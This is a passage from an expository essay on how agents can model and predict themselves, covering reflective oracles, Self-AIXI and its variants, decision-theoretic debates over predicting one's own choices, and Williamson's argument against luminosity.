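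A candidate in this proof is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1. It gives a probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and a supposed probability that each program outputs 1. The reaction takes a candidate and returns all the acceptable revisions of it. In a revision, the oracle's probability of answering 1 to (*M*, *p*) is 1 if the old probability for *M* was above *p*, and 0 if it was below *p*. If it was exactly *p*, any value from 0 to 1 is acceptable. The revised probability for a program is found by following the program for one step. If the step is a coin toss, for example, the revised probability is the average of the old probabilities for the two states the program might move to. If the step is a query, the average is weighted by the old probabilities of the oracle's answers. A list that is an acceptable revision of itself describes a reflective oracle.

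The theorem needs several hypotheses, and each excludes a way in which a fixed point could fail to exist.

- The space of candidates must be convex, so that every mixture of two candidates is a candidate. A circle is not convex, and turning it by a quarter leaves no point where it was.
- The space must be compact, which rules out solutions that slip away over a missing edge. Halving every number greater than 0 and at most 1 has no fixed point, because the natural one, 0, is missing.
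- The set of acceptable revisions must never be empty, and it must be closed and convex. This is where the freedom to randomise comes in. If the oracle had to answer a definite 0 or 1 at the threshold, the set would contain two points and nothing between them, and the program *L* would have no solution.
- The reaction must have a closed graph. This means that if a series of candidates approaches a limit, and acceptable revisions of them approach a limit too, the second limit is an acceptable revision of the first. This condition replaces continuity, and it allows jumps if the reaction includes everything between the two sides of the jump.

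The closed-graph condition holds here. If the limiting list puts *M* strictly above *p*, then all sufficiently late lists in the series do too, so the oracle answers 1 in all their revisions and therefore in the limit of those revisions. If the limiting list puts *M* exactly at *p*, every answer is acceptable, so the condition holds whatever the revisions converge to. Each query therefore has a threshold like the voters' jump at 0.5 with the vertical line filled in.

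The last step is to show that the supposed probabilities are the real ones. By following a program for more and more steps, we can show that its supposed probability of outputting 1 is at least the real probability that it outputs 1, and at most the real probability that it does not output 0. If the program is certain to output 0 or 1, these bounds are equal, so the supposed probability is the real one. Otherwise the bounds may differ. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability 0.2, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and runs forever with probability 0.3, the oracle answers as if the probability of a 1 were some value between 0.2 and 0.5. The oracle's answers therefore do not reveal whether a program stops.

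The proof shows that the oracle exists but doesn't construct it. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm's guesses converge on them, but nobody can know how close the current guess is.

### Choosing an action with one query

An agent can also use the oracle to choose actions. Fallenstein and colleagues consider an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, in a world that may contain other agents of the same kind. The agent rates outcomes by a utility between 0 and 1 and wants the action with the higher expected utility. It cannot find this action by simulating its world, because the other agents might be simulating it. Instead it uses a program *E* that outputs 1 with probability (*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2, where *u*₁ and *u*₀ are the utilities of what would happen after each action. Averaged over possible outcomes, this probability is more than 1/2 exactly when action 1 is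 better. The agent submits the query (*E*, 1/2) and takes the action the oracle returns.

Suppose action 0 pays $20, with a utility of 1, and action 1 pays $15, with a utility of 0.75. *E* then outputs 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2, or 0.375. This is below 1/2, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20. With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then the better of those two with the third, and so on. The loop does not reappear when *E* has to compute what other agents do, because each of those agents makes a single query and stops.

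If all the agents use the same oracle, they play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Each player's strategy is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to that player's query. The two conditions on the oracle mean that a player always takes an action if it is strictly better and randomizes only when both actions are equally good, which is what a Nash equilibrium with two actions requires.

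In Matching Pennies, let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads, and let winning have a utility of 1 and losing 0. The first player does better with heads if *s*₂ is above 1/2, and the second does better with heads if *s*₁ is below 1/2. If *s*₂ were above 1/2, the oracle's answer would make the first player choose heads for certain. The second would then choose tails for certain, so *s*₂ would be 0, contradicting the assumption. Similar reasoning rules out every other case except *s*₁ = *s*₂ = 1/2. The randomness in the players' moves comes from the oracle, which randomizes at thresholds where a definite answer would be wrong, and not from a coin toss in either program.

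If such a game has rational payoffs, then for each of its equilibria some reflective oracle makes the agents play it. Conversely, Fallenstein and colleagues turn any finite set of queries into a game whose equilibria supply the oracle's answers, provided the queries' programs consult the oracle only about one another and only a limited number of times. For example, the query of the contrarian program *L* becomes a three-player game. The main player receives 1/2 for playing 0. For playing 1, the main player receives 1 if the second player plays 0, and nothing otherwise. The third player's payoffs force the second player, in equilibrium, to use the same odds as the main player. The main player is then willing to mix only if those odds are even, which is the answer found above. For these finite sets, finding consistent self-predictions is therefore the same kind of problem as finding equilibria.

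### What the agent cannot find out

An agent can use the oracle to narrow down its own probability of acting in a certain way. It first submits a query with *p* = 1/2, then one with 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten queries give the probability to within a thousandth. If a query lands exactly on the true value, the answer may be random, but either answer leaves the true value at the edge of the remaining range. Meulemans and colleagues point out that this search reaches the correct value only in the limit. The agent cannot learn from any finite series of answers that its probability is exactly 1/2 rather than very slightly more.

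A better oracle could not remove this restriction. Suppose an oracle reported the exact probability that a program outputs 1. Let *D* be a program that reads the oracle's report about *D* and outputs 1 if the reported probability is at most 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The true probability is then 1 if the report is at most 1/2 and 0 if it is higher, so every possible report is wrong.

Forecasting probabilities instead of definite outcomes does not by itself guarantee a consistent prediction of a contrarian device. The box that flashes green with probability 1 − *p* after a forecast of *p* has a fixed point, at *p* = 1/2, because its reaction is continuous. A box that flashes green whenever *p* is at most 1/2, and red otherwise, has none. Reflective oracles work for every program because they answer only whether a probability is above a threshold, randomizing where necessary, and never reveal the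 probability itself. An agent that can read its forecast as an exact number and reacts discontinuously to it is not guaranteed a consistent forecast.

The oracle also predicts only the probability of each outcome, not which outcome will occur. Someone who wants to know what *L* will output tomorrow can learn that the chances are even, but further queries will not reveal the output, because tomorrow's call will use fresh randomness. The agent that prefers $20 to $15 takes the $20 with probability 1, so knowing the probabilities is enough to predict its choice. They are not enough only when an agent is exactly indifferent or defies its own forecast.

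The data a learning predictor sees can also depend on its forecasts. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method that considers every program that might be generating a series of bits, and gives shorter programs more weight. The usual version of this predictor is harder to compute than any of the sources it considers, so a source that consults the predictor need not be among its hypotheses. Adding an ordinary, deterministic oracle doesn't solve this, because the predictor is still harder to compute than the sources that use the oracle. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, shows that with a reflective oracle the best predictor belongs to its own class of hypotheses, and so does every source that can be computed from its forecasts.

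Suppose a source queries the oracle about whether the predictor gives a probability above 1/2 that the next bit is 1, and outputs the opposite of the answer. Whenever the forecast is not exactly 1/2, the source is certain to output the bit that the predictor gave the lower probability, so the predictor loses more than one bit on a logarithmic score. But the source is one of the predictor's hypotheses, so the predictor's expected loss relative to it cannot exceed the length of the source's shortest description. If that length is 200 bits, the expected number of rounds in which the forecast differs from 1/2 is less than 200.

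Kusum also builds hypotheses from the predictor's own forecasts of its data. Suppose every second bit repeats the one before it, while the rest follow no computable rule. One hypothesis in the class predicts the repeats and copies the predictor's forecasts for the other bits. The predictor cannot do much worse overall than this hypothesis, and since the two make the same forecasts for the other bits, the predictor has to learn to predict the repeats.

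### Several consistent answers

The program *L* has only one consistent answer, but a program that follows its own forecast has several. Let *T* submit the query (*T*, 1/2) and output whatever the oracle answers. If the oracle always answers 1, *T* always outputs 1, and the answer is correct. Always answering 0 is also correct, as is answering 1 with probability 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one can fix an oracle's behaviour on some queries and still find suitable answers to all the rest, so each of these three answers belongs to some reflective oracle, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one.

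With several agents, the oracle determines which equilibrium they reach. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each only wants to choose the same side as the other. They can both choose the left, both choose the right, or both choose at random, in which case they fail to coordinate half the time. All three are equilibria, and for each there is a reflective oracle that leads to it. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know. The theorem about Nash equilibria thus assumes that the players have the same oracle, and does not explain how two drivers without a shared oracle would come to agree.

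Large groups have the same problem. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy are hermits, and their reactions tend to lead to a single stable outcome. Depositors who withdraw their money because they expect others to do so are trackers, so either a forecast of a bank run or a forecast of calm can come true if depositors trust it.

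Accuracy alone does not determine which fixed point comes about. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) compares two kinds of predictor. The first treats the outcome as given, makes the best forecast of it, and repeats this after seeing the forecast's effect. If its forecasts converge, the fixed point they reach depends on accidents such as where it started. The second takes its own influence into account and chooses the forecast that will score best. For a program like *T*, the second predictor would avoid the answer of 1/2, which leaves the outcome uncertain, and choose a forecast that makes the program's behaviour certain one way or the other.

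A consistent forecast can even be the least informative one available. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can pass every test of the kind described above while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. Suppose, for example, that each pupil's chance of passing an exam equals the school's forecast. If the school forecasts 1/2 for everybody, half of them pass, which matches the forecast, and the average squared error is 1/4. If it forecasts 1 for everybody, they all pass and the error is zero. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable predictions to echo chambers, because the evidence that a prediction produces gives no reason to change it. A school that forecast 1/2 could not learn from its records that forecasting 1 would have been more accurate and would have got every pupil through.

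## The view that modelling one's own policy is enough

Someone deciding whether to buy a year's gym membership has to predict how often they will go. They do not need to know the state of their muscles and nerves, except where it affects how often they will go. On this view, the same is true of agents in general. The value of what an agent does now depends on what it will do later, so it needs a policy self-model and can largely manage without a state self-model.

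Breuer's capacity limit then matters much less. As with the thermostat, a policy can be far shorter than a description of the state, and even a long program needs no extra storage, because the agent already contains it and can consult it. If the program has no shortcuts, the agent still cannot learn a decision early by running it. But the agent may be able to predict the decision from its own past behaviour, as people do when they expect to stop going to the gym because they have stopped before.

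### An agent that predicts its own actions

AIXI, an ideal agent that is not part of its environment, does not predict its own actions; its model takes them as inputs. It updates a weighted mixture of environments on what it perceives, then searches through every possible future, assuming that it will take the best action at each later step. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an exposition of AIXI, mentions the idea of treating actions as random variables but does not explore it.

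Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, define an agent called Self-AIXI that does predict its actions. It has a second mixture, ζ, over policies it might be following. After a history *h* of actions and perceptions, its probability for its own next action *a* is

ζ(*a* | *h*) = Σ ω(π | *h*) π(*a* | *h*)

The sum runs over the policies π in some class. The term π(*a* | *h*) is the probability that π takes action *a* after *h*, and ω(π | *h*) is the weight the agent currently gives to π. Each time the agent acts, it uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the policies that made the action likely, and so learns its policy from its own actions.

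To choose an action, Self-AIXI calculates a value for each one:

Q(*h*, *a*) = E[*r* + γ*V*(*hae*)]

Here *e* is what the agent perceives after acting, *r* is the reward that comes with it, and γ is a discount factor below 1. The expectation is taken under ξ, the agent's mixture over environments. *V*(*hae*) is the expected value of everything that follows if ζ chooses the agent's later actions. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q. AIXI would use the same formula, but with *V* computed for the best possible later actions.

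*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025), an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a two-step example called "sink or swim". An agent on an island can stay or jump into the sea, and once in the water it can swim to a better island or sink. Let swimming across be worth 1, staying 0.5 and sinking 0. Wyeth's agent drowns if it sinks, but suppose instead that a lifeguard always brings it back, that it faces the same choice every morning, and that it cares only about the current day.

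Suppose the agent considers two policies. The bold policy, with a weight of 0.4, jumps nine times in ten and then always swims. The timid policy, with a weight of 0.6, jumps one time in ten and then always sinks. To evaluate jumping, the agent has to update on the supposition that it jumps. The bold policy's weight becomes 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, the timid policy's becomes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the probability of swimming is 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86. Jumping is therefore worth about 0.86 and staying 0.5, so the agent jumps. In the water, swimming is worth 1 and sinking 0, so it swims. This rules out the timid policy, and the agent now expects to swim.

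Self-AIXI looks only one step ahead, but its improvements can accumulate. Its self-model learns that the agent always makes a one-step improvement, and predicts that it will keep doing so. Improving on that prediction by one more step amounts to looking two steps ahead, and so on. Some game-playing programs, such as MuZero, use a similar method, in which a policy learns to predict the moves that a search would choose. Catt and colleagues also compared practical approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five test environments. The self-predicting agent did better in three and equally well in the other two.

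### Why the agent must be one of its own hypotheses

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches that of AIXI, but only under certain assumptions, one of which is that the class of policies it considers includes its own. This is the grain-of-truth condition applied to the agent itself. Without it, the self-model may never learn to predict the agent's actions correctly, and the agent would then keep evaluating its options using wrong predictions of what it will do later.

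Adding Self-AIXI's missing policy to the class does not generally solve the problem, because the policy is calculated from the mixture over that class. Adding the policy changes the mixture, which can change the values of the actions and therefore the policy, and the new policy may also be missing from the class. A mixture can be added to its own class without this problem, because it stays the same once the weights are rescaled.

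Wyeth and colleagues point out that the original proof assumed such a class without constructing one, and they construct one with a reflective oracle. The class contains every policy that a program can compute with the oracle, a mixture that gives each of these policies some weight, and a version of Self-AIXI that uses this mixture and, where necessary, chooses at random between equally good actions. The environments can use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues think it makes more sense for a single agent to use one oracle for its beliefs about itself and its world than for separate players to share one.

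Wyeth and colleagues also correct one of the original formulas for Q, which averages over policies with the weights the agent had before it supposed that it took the action. On the island, those weights would make jumping worth 0.4 instead of 0.86, and the agent would stay where it was. They believe the formula was a slip, since it conflicts with the rest of the original paper. It would also change Self-AIXI from an evidential reasoner to a causal one. In causal decision theory an agent counts only what an action would bring about, while in evidential decision theory it also counts what the action would be evidence of, such as the boldness that a jump indicates but does not cause.

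### Actions the agent never takes

Another assumption in the proof has been harder to justify. Catt and colleagues call a policy "sensible off-policy" if its shortfall from the best achievable value is not much greater after an arbitrary action than after the actions it takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, the expected shortfall may be at most about 1.1 times as great. They conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in unusual cases. Wyeth and colleagues keep the condition as it is, and note that nobody had shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. Meulemans and colleagues report that a corresponding condition fails for their agents when the agents use Solomonoff induction.

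A change to the island example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the bold and timid policies each jump half the time, so a jump does not favour one over the other. Add a third policy that never jumps but would swim if it were in the water. The weights are 0.2 for the bold policy, 0.3 for the timid one and 0.5 for the third. When the agent supposes that it jumps, it rules out the third policy and is left with the other two in the ratio 2 to 3, so it values jumping at 0.4 and stays. The third policy describes the agent exactly, because the agent stays but would choose to swim if it were in the water.

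The agent's class therefore contains its true policy, and after ten mornings on the island the agent gives that policy, the third, a weight of more than 99.9%. But it still values jumping at 0.4, because supposing a jump rules out the third policy however much weight it has, and ten mornings of staying leave the relative weights of the other two unchanged. The agent predicts every action it takes and still gets 0.5 a day instead of 1. The off-policy condition would exclude this case, since the expected shortfall is 0.6 after a jump and 0 after staying. Wyeth objects that the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, since in effect the agent has to know, without ever having jumped, that it would swim.

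One solution is to make the agent sometimes act at random. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) analyses a version of Self-AIXI that picks a random action with probability τ and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q. With τ = 0.1 and two actions, the island agent jumps about once in twenty mornings even while jumping has the lower Q. After jumping, it swims 95% of the time, and a single swim rules out the timid policy. The agent has at least a one in 8,000 chance of carrying out any given three-step plan, so its predictions about the results of such plans cannot stay badly wrong forever.

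Kim and Lee prove that this agent eventually comes close to the best possible performance without the off-policy condition. It still needs a grain of truth, which a reflective oracle can again provide. Because of the random actions, its performance never quite reaches the optimum. Their argument limits the eventual shortfall to about 2τ/(1 − γ) on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.02 if τ is 0.001 and γ is 0.9. On the island with τ = 0.1, an agent that has learned to jump still sometimes stays or sinks by accident, and averages about 0.93 a day. Wyeth's original version has no lifeguard, so an agent that explores this way risks drowning every time it is in the water.

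Kim and Lee also describe an agent that has no separate model of its environment. It directly predicts the total reward that will follow each action and usually picks the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally explores. The rewards depend on what the agent does later, so even without a model of the world, it needs self-reference, meaning its hypotheses must include the agent itself.

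Another solution is to plan further ahead. An agent that chooses both of the day's actions in advance would see that it can jump and then swim, and would value jumping at 1. If three consecutive steps depended on self-trust, it would have to plan all three in advance. Meulemans and colleagues show that agents don't need the off-policy condition if their planning horizon keeps growing and their calculations keep getting more accurate. Their result guarantees that each agent's policy becomes nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, which may still be wrong about actions it never takes.

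### One model or two

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment. Its actions change only the weights of policies, and its perceptions change only the weights of environments. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues instead have one mixture over whole universes, which they update on both actions and perceptions, so an action can be evidence about the world.

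Suppose an agent and its exact copy sit in separate rooms, and each has to choose left or right. The agent considers two universes equally likely, one in which both choose left and one in which both choose right. If it supposes that it chooses left, it becomes certain that its copy does too. An agent that modelled itself and its copy separately, giving each equal odds of left and right, would still put the chance of its copy choosing left at one half. Meulemans and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to explain why copies might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. They also show that a Solomonoff prior over universes always links beliefs about the agent with beliefs about its environment, because a universe whose parts share a program has a shorter description.

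Wyeth also studies an agent that applies Solomonoff induction, with a reflective oracle, to the combined series of actions and perceptions. Like Self-AIXI, it looks one step ahead. Wyeth thinks it makes surprisingly little difference whether an agent uses one model for both actions and perceptions or a separate model for each. In the reflective-oracle setting, each kind of mixture assigns every history at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the other assigns it, so each can learn whatever the other can. An agent with separate models can learn to predict its copy if the environments it considers include one that reads its action and imitates it.

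Both accounts seem right, but about different decisions. If the fixed fraction is tiny, the two kinds of agent can disagree for a long time. They can disagree permanently about actions that neither ever takes. A single decision about a copy depends entirely on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the imitating environment misdescribes the causes and that giving it much weight is hard to justify, whereas two copies of one program are a simple hypothesis. The difference between the agents matters much less for predicting what the agent will actually do and see over a long life.

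A joint model can also trap an agent in bad behaviour. The agent may believe that departing from its usual behaviour would be a sign that it lived in a terrible universe. It then never departs from that behaviour, so it never finds out that the belief is false. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policies in any environment, there are beliefs that make those policies look best and that experience never contradicts. In such cases the agent predicts itself perfectly, but its behaviour can be arbitrarily bad.

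### How much an agent should trust itself

When AIXI plans, it assumes that it will carry out every later step. The ideal agent of Meulemans and colleagues plans the same way, though it also has a self-model that learns to predict its actions. Their more limited agents make this assumption for a fixed number of steps and rely on their self-models after that. Self-AIXI and Wyeth's agent choose only the present action and predict their later ones.

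Wyeth tried to prove that an agent of this last kind needs only modest self-trust. Under the proposed theorem, the agent performs close to optimally if it gives a high enough probability to the hypothesis that it will keep choosing as it does now in the actual environment. Wyeth has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated, because the agent may undervalue actions it does not take. For example, the island agent that never jumps is more than 99.9% sure of the truth about itself, but the value it gives to jumping comes entirely from the remaining probability of less than 0.1%.

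An agent can also trust its later self too much. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. An agent that plans every step like AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its actions from experience can learn that it misbehaves there. No fixed planning horizon suits both the robot, which needs to distrust its later self, and the island agent, which needs to trust it. An agent can learn to distinguish the two cases from experience, but only if it has been in the water and in the contaminated room.

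### Whether one can predict a choice while making it

Some philosophers, most famously Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, think that an agent should not have probabilities for the options it is deliberating about. Levi's slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. One of their arguments starts from the common practice of measuring a person's probability for an event by the price they would pay for a bet on it. Suppose a woman in a café is about to order coffee, which is worth a dollar more to her than tea. Someone offers her a ticket that pays $10 if she orders tea. She can buy the ticket and order tea, so she would pay up to $9 for it. By the usual measure her probability for tea is 90%, although a moment ago she was almost certain to order coffee, because the price reflects what she wants rather than what she expects.

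They also argue that such probabilities are no use in making a choice. To decide between coffee and tea, she compares how good each would be, and it does not matter how likely she is to order either. Levi adds that an act is not a real option for her if she is certain she will not do it. If she knew which option was best and were certain that she would choose rationally, she would have only one option left and nothing to deliberate about.

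Włodek Rabinowicz argued in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) that deliberation and self-prediction are compatible. Alan Hájek went further in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), defending it as rational to have these probabilities and rejecting several of the main arguments against them. The betting argument seems to prove too little. The offer of the ticket gives the woman a new reason to order tea, so we cannot infer what she expected before the offer from the price she would pay, but it does not follow that she expected nothing. She may also need the probability for other purposes. If the café has one portion of coffee left, her probability that it will run out in the next minute depends on how likely she thinks she is to order it.

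Levi's point about certainty is harder to dismiss, but it still allows an agent to assign its own actions any probability strictly between 0 and 1. Meulemans and colleagues require their agents to give every possible action some probability at every point, because the result of supposing an action with zero probability is undefined. Wyeth's agent meets this requirement automatically. But it might become nearly certain of its future decisions by reading its own source code, and Wyeth leaves open how it would then value the actions it had almost ruled out.

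The dispute has a limited effect on policy self-models because the objection concerns the options an agent is choosing between now, while Self-AIXI mainly needs probabilities for what it will do later. Someone deciding in January whether to join a gym can still predict that they will skip it in March. Wyeth applies Levi's slogan to AIXI, which has no probabilities for any of its own actions.

Probabilities for the present action do matter when an agent treats that action as evidence. The island agent learned from supposing a jump only because the bold policy made a jump more likely than the timid one did. In the example with the copy, the conclusion depends entirely on what each universe implies about the agent's present choice. A causal decision theorist would not count this evidence and could agree with Spohn that the probabilities are no use in choosing. An evidential decision theorist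 would find it harder to agree if the evidence comes from a mixture of hypotheses about what the agent is like.

### What a policy self-model leaves out

A policy self-model learned from behaviour can reveal damage only through its effects on behaviour. A thermostat whose battery is running down may behave normally until it stops, so the problem would show up beforehand in a state self-model containing only the battery voltage, but not in a log of the thermostat's actions. If the designer lets the thermostat perceive the voltage, it can learn how the voltage affects its actions. This adds one coarse fact about its state to a policy self-model without requiring the complete description that Breuer's theorem rules out, though someone has to know in advance which facts to measure.

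Wyeth shows that an agent with a joint model can learn to allow for interference with its actions if the reflective-oracle class includes that interference and every action keeps some fixed chance of occurring. But if a fault always swaps left and right, the agent works out that going left is best, selects left, and goes right. Wyeth considers this acceptable, arguing that a decision theory should identify the best action for an agent that controls which action it takes. An earlier design by Wyeth and Hutter handles the swap by recomputing the agent's true past actions at each step.

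Self-AIXI also assumes that its record of the past is correct. If someone alters the record, the agent will learn a policy it never followed. Meulemans and colleagues describe a related problem as unsolved, which is how an agent can safely change its own decision procedure or goals. After such a change, its past behaviour may be a poor guide to what it will do.

The theory is least helpful on hardware limits. Wyeth discusses a game, devised by Nate Soares of MIRI, in which a box holds ten prizes. An agent can take one prize or try to get all ten by a very long calculation, but the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent. An approximation of AIXI that controls which calculations run on its hardware could learn from experience that long ones make it hot. AIXI itself has unlimited computing power, so it would never have a reason to save effort, write down an intermediate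 result or use a calculator. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with such matters. The guarantees for self-predicting agents have the same weakness, because the ideal agents are not computable. Meulemans and colleagues think any practical approximation of their agents will probably lose the grain of truth, and they leave open how quickly its predictions would then get worse.

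## The view that self-knowledge always needs a margin for error

An agent can predict its own behaviour well and still be unable to tell which side of a boundary it is on when it is close to that boundary. Williamson (1996) argued that this happens with almost every condition a person can be in, including feelings. His example is a woman who warms up imperceptibly between dawn and noon. He argued that if feeling cold were luminous, meaning that anyone who felt cold was in a position to know it, she would still feel cold at noon.

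### Five premises

Suppose dawn comes at six, so that the morning lasts 21.6 million milliseconds. The argument has five premises:

- Luminosity: whenever she feels cold, she is in a position to know that she does.
- Attention: she thinks as hard as she can all morning about whether she feels cold, so if she is in a position to know it, she does know it.
- Margin: if she knows at one millisecond that she feels cold, she still feels cold at the next.
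- Beginning: she feels cold at dawn.
- End: she does not feel cold at noon.

She feels cold at dawn, so by luminosity and attention she knows that she does. By the margin premise, she still feels cold a millisecond later. Luminosity and attention apply again, so she knows this too, and by the margin premise she feels cold a millisecond after that. Repeating these steps 21.6 million times leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon, which contradicts the last premise. Williamson concludes that luminosity is false.

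The same reasoning applies to anything that can fade gradually. *Luminosity Regained* (Berker 2008) mentions a pain that slowly subsides and two words that slowly drift apart in meaning. Williamson also uses margins for error to argue against the principle that whoever knows something can know that they know it. He later extended them to probabilities with the example of an unmarked clock.

Nobody disputes the beginning and the end, because the story stipulates them. Berker raises a doubt about attention, since making up one's mind may take longer than a millisecond, but spreading the same number of steps over a longer period removes the doubt. Smithies notes in *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency* that some theories of vagueness avoid the contradiction by giving up classical logic or semantics. Most critics reject the margin premise, for different reasons. Brueckner and Fiocco, Neta and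 Rohrbaugh, Comesaña, and Conee deny that knowledge must be safe from error at all. Wong thinks the premise is a disguised sorites. Berker, Weatherson, Ramachandran, Vogel and Cohen object to the particular versions of safety, or the extra assumptions, that Williamson needs to derive the premise.

### From safe belief to a margin

The usual case for the margin premise begins with lucky guesses. In one of Berker's examples, someone decides out of sheer pessimism that their lottery ticket will lose, and it does. They did not know it would lose, because if the balls had bounced slightly differently, the same belief would have been false. This suggests a safety requirement, on which a person knows something only if it is true in all sufficiently similar cases in which they believe it.

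The safety requirement does not entail the margin premise, because it rules out only nearby false beliefs. The woman might stop believing that she feels cold at the same millisecond she stops feeling cold, and then she never has a false belief. The margin premise would follow if we also assumed that whatever she believes at one millisecond she believes at the next, but 21.6 million applications of that assumption would have her still believing at noon that she feels cold. Berker points out that this is a sorites paradox, like the argument that nobody is bald because losing one hair never makes anyone bald. Wong makes a similar complaint, deriving the margin premise from the claim that if she feels cold at one millisecond she feels cold at the next, which is plainly a sorites step.

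Srinivasan closes the gap with a weaker assumption about what the woman could easily have believed. Suppose she feels cold and believes it, and a millisecond later both the feeling and the belief are gone. According to Srinivasan, there is still a very similar possible case in which she feels exactly as she does at that later moment but believes that she feels cold. She avoided that false belief only by luck, so her earlier belief was not safe.

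This assumption rests on the empirical claim that if creatures like us believe something in one situation, they have some disposition to believe it in very similar ones. Someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and thinks it holds a lot is disposed to think the same of a jar of 999. The claim does not imply that the woman believes at noon that she feels cold, because someone can be disposed to believe something without believing it.

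Berker replies that even the weaker assumption, applied enough times, implies that someone could feel as hot as if they were at the centre of the sun and still believe they felt cold. Srinivasan and Smith, in *Is ~K~KP a Luminous Condition?*, answer that a long chain of very similar cases can end in a very different one. Srinivasan suggests that prolonged psychological priming might produce such a person, whose existence would not threaten anyone's ordinary knowledge. Larrauri Pertierra (2024), in *Luminosity and Dispositions to Believe*, still sees a risk of a sorites in any rule that carries beliefs or dispositions from one case to the next. A defender of luminosity can stop the chain by denying the rule, which amounts to claiming that people can tell neighbouring feelings apart.

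One way to test whether an argument is a sorites is to make its vague word precise. If "bald" meant having fewer than 1,000 hairs, one hair could obviously make the difference. Srinivasan's argument still works when the word is made precise. Suppose "feeling cold" meant having at least 100 units of some sensation. A woman with exactly 100 units would still be disposed to judge 99.99 units in the same way, so the precise boundary would not help her. The charge of sorites therefore succeeds against the crude bridge from belief to belief, but much less clearly against Srinivasan's.

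### Whether a feeling and the belief about it can come apart

Berker's deeper objection is that the argument works only if feelings and beliefs about them can fail to match even after ideal reflection, which defenders of luminosity deny. Many of them think there is a constitutive connection between a feeling and the belief that one has it, meaning that the connection is part of what it is to have the feeling. Weatherson, for example, suggests that a single brain state might be both the feeling and the belief. Suppose that once the woman has done everything she can to decide whether she feels cold, she believes that she does only if she does. Then the similar case that Srinivasan describes, in which she has the later feeling and the earlier belief, is impossible.

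The objection does not apply to beliefs about the weather. If someone's beliefs about whether it was below freezing outside switched at exactly the right millisecond, that would be a fluke. Berker thinks feelings are different because people do not learn about them through anything like an inner sense organ. In support, Berker cites Ernest Sosa's example of someone who believes he has a splitting headache when he has none, and whose other beliefs about his experiences are just as wrong. Berker finds such a being impossible, which suggests some connection between experience and belief. But Berker leaves open whether the connection is close enough to block the argument, since a person who could not be wildly wrong about their experiences could still make small mistakes.

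Williamson's other defence of the margin premise uses degrees of confidence instead of belief, and is meant to work even if the connection is perfect. In Srinivasan's formulation, the woman knows that she feels cold only if she does feel cold in every sufficiently similar case in which her confidence is at most slightly lower. Suppose a person counts as believing something once their confidence reaches 80%, and the woman's confidence falls steadily from 100% at dawn to 0% at noon. At the last millisecond at which she feels cold, she is just confident enough to believe it. A millisecond later she no longer feels cold and no longer believes that she does, but her confidence has fallen by only about five millionths of a percentage point, so she is still almost 80% confident of something false.

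Berker thinks this requirement is too strict and shows why using "freezons", an imaginary unit for how cold someone feels. The woman goes from 50 freezons at dawn to −50 at noon, and her confidence that she feels cold falls at the same pace. She counts as feeling cold above 30 freezons and as believing it above 80% confidence, so her belief ends exactly when the feeling does. She never makes a mistake, yet under the confidence requirement she lacks knowledge at the end. Berker compares her to a light that turns red when a room gets too warm. By the same standard, the light would be reliable only if its colour changed instantly, which is more than anyone requires of a light.

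Srinivasan answers that the freezon woman is not a very good judge. At 0 freezons she is nowhere near feeling cold, but she is still 50% confident that she feels cold. Srinivasan's Henrietta, who watches full glasses drain, is a better judge. Her confidence that a glass is at least half empty stays near 0% until just before the halfway point, then climbs steeply to 80% at exactly half. But she is already 79% confident when the glass is 49% empty. Confidence in this debate means willingness to rely on a claim when deciding what to do. If Henrietta made several independent decisions at that point, we could therefore expect her to base some of them on a falsehood. Srinivasan thinks this undermines Henrietta's claim to know, a moment later, that the glass is at least half empty.

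The two sides now agree on most of the facts, including that if a person's confidence changes continuously, it will be nearly as high just outside the boundary as just inside it. They disagree about whether a true belief right at the boundary counts as knowledge. Berker's light supports a relaxed standard, and Srinivasan points out that even under the strict one, poor judges know things much of the time. Henrietta is just as likely to act on a falsehood near the boundary under either standard, and for an agent that has to act, that matters more than which standard is right.

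Goldstein and Waxman (2020), in *Losing confidence in luminosity*, give a model in which one can measure how much knowledge the limit rules out. Coldness runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the woman's confidence at two levels counts as similar if the levels are less than 0.02 apart. Suppose she feels cold above 0.5. The confidence requirement then rules out knowledge at 0.51, because her confidence there is similar to her confidence at 0.50, but it doesn't rule out knowledge at the other 49 levels at which she feels cold. If her confidence were similar at any two levels less than 0.1 apart, she would lack knowledge at nine of the fifty.

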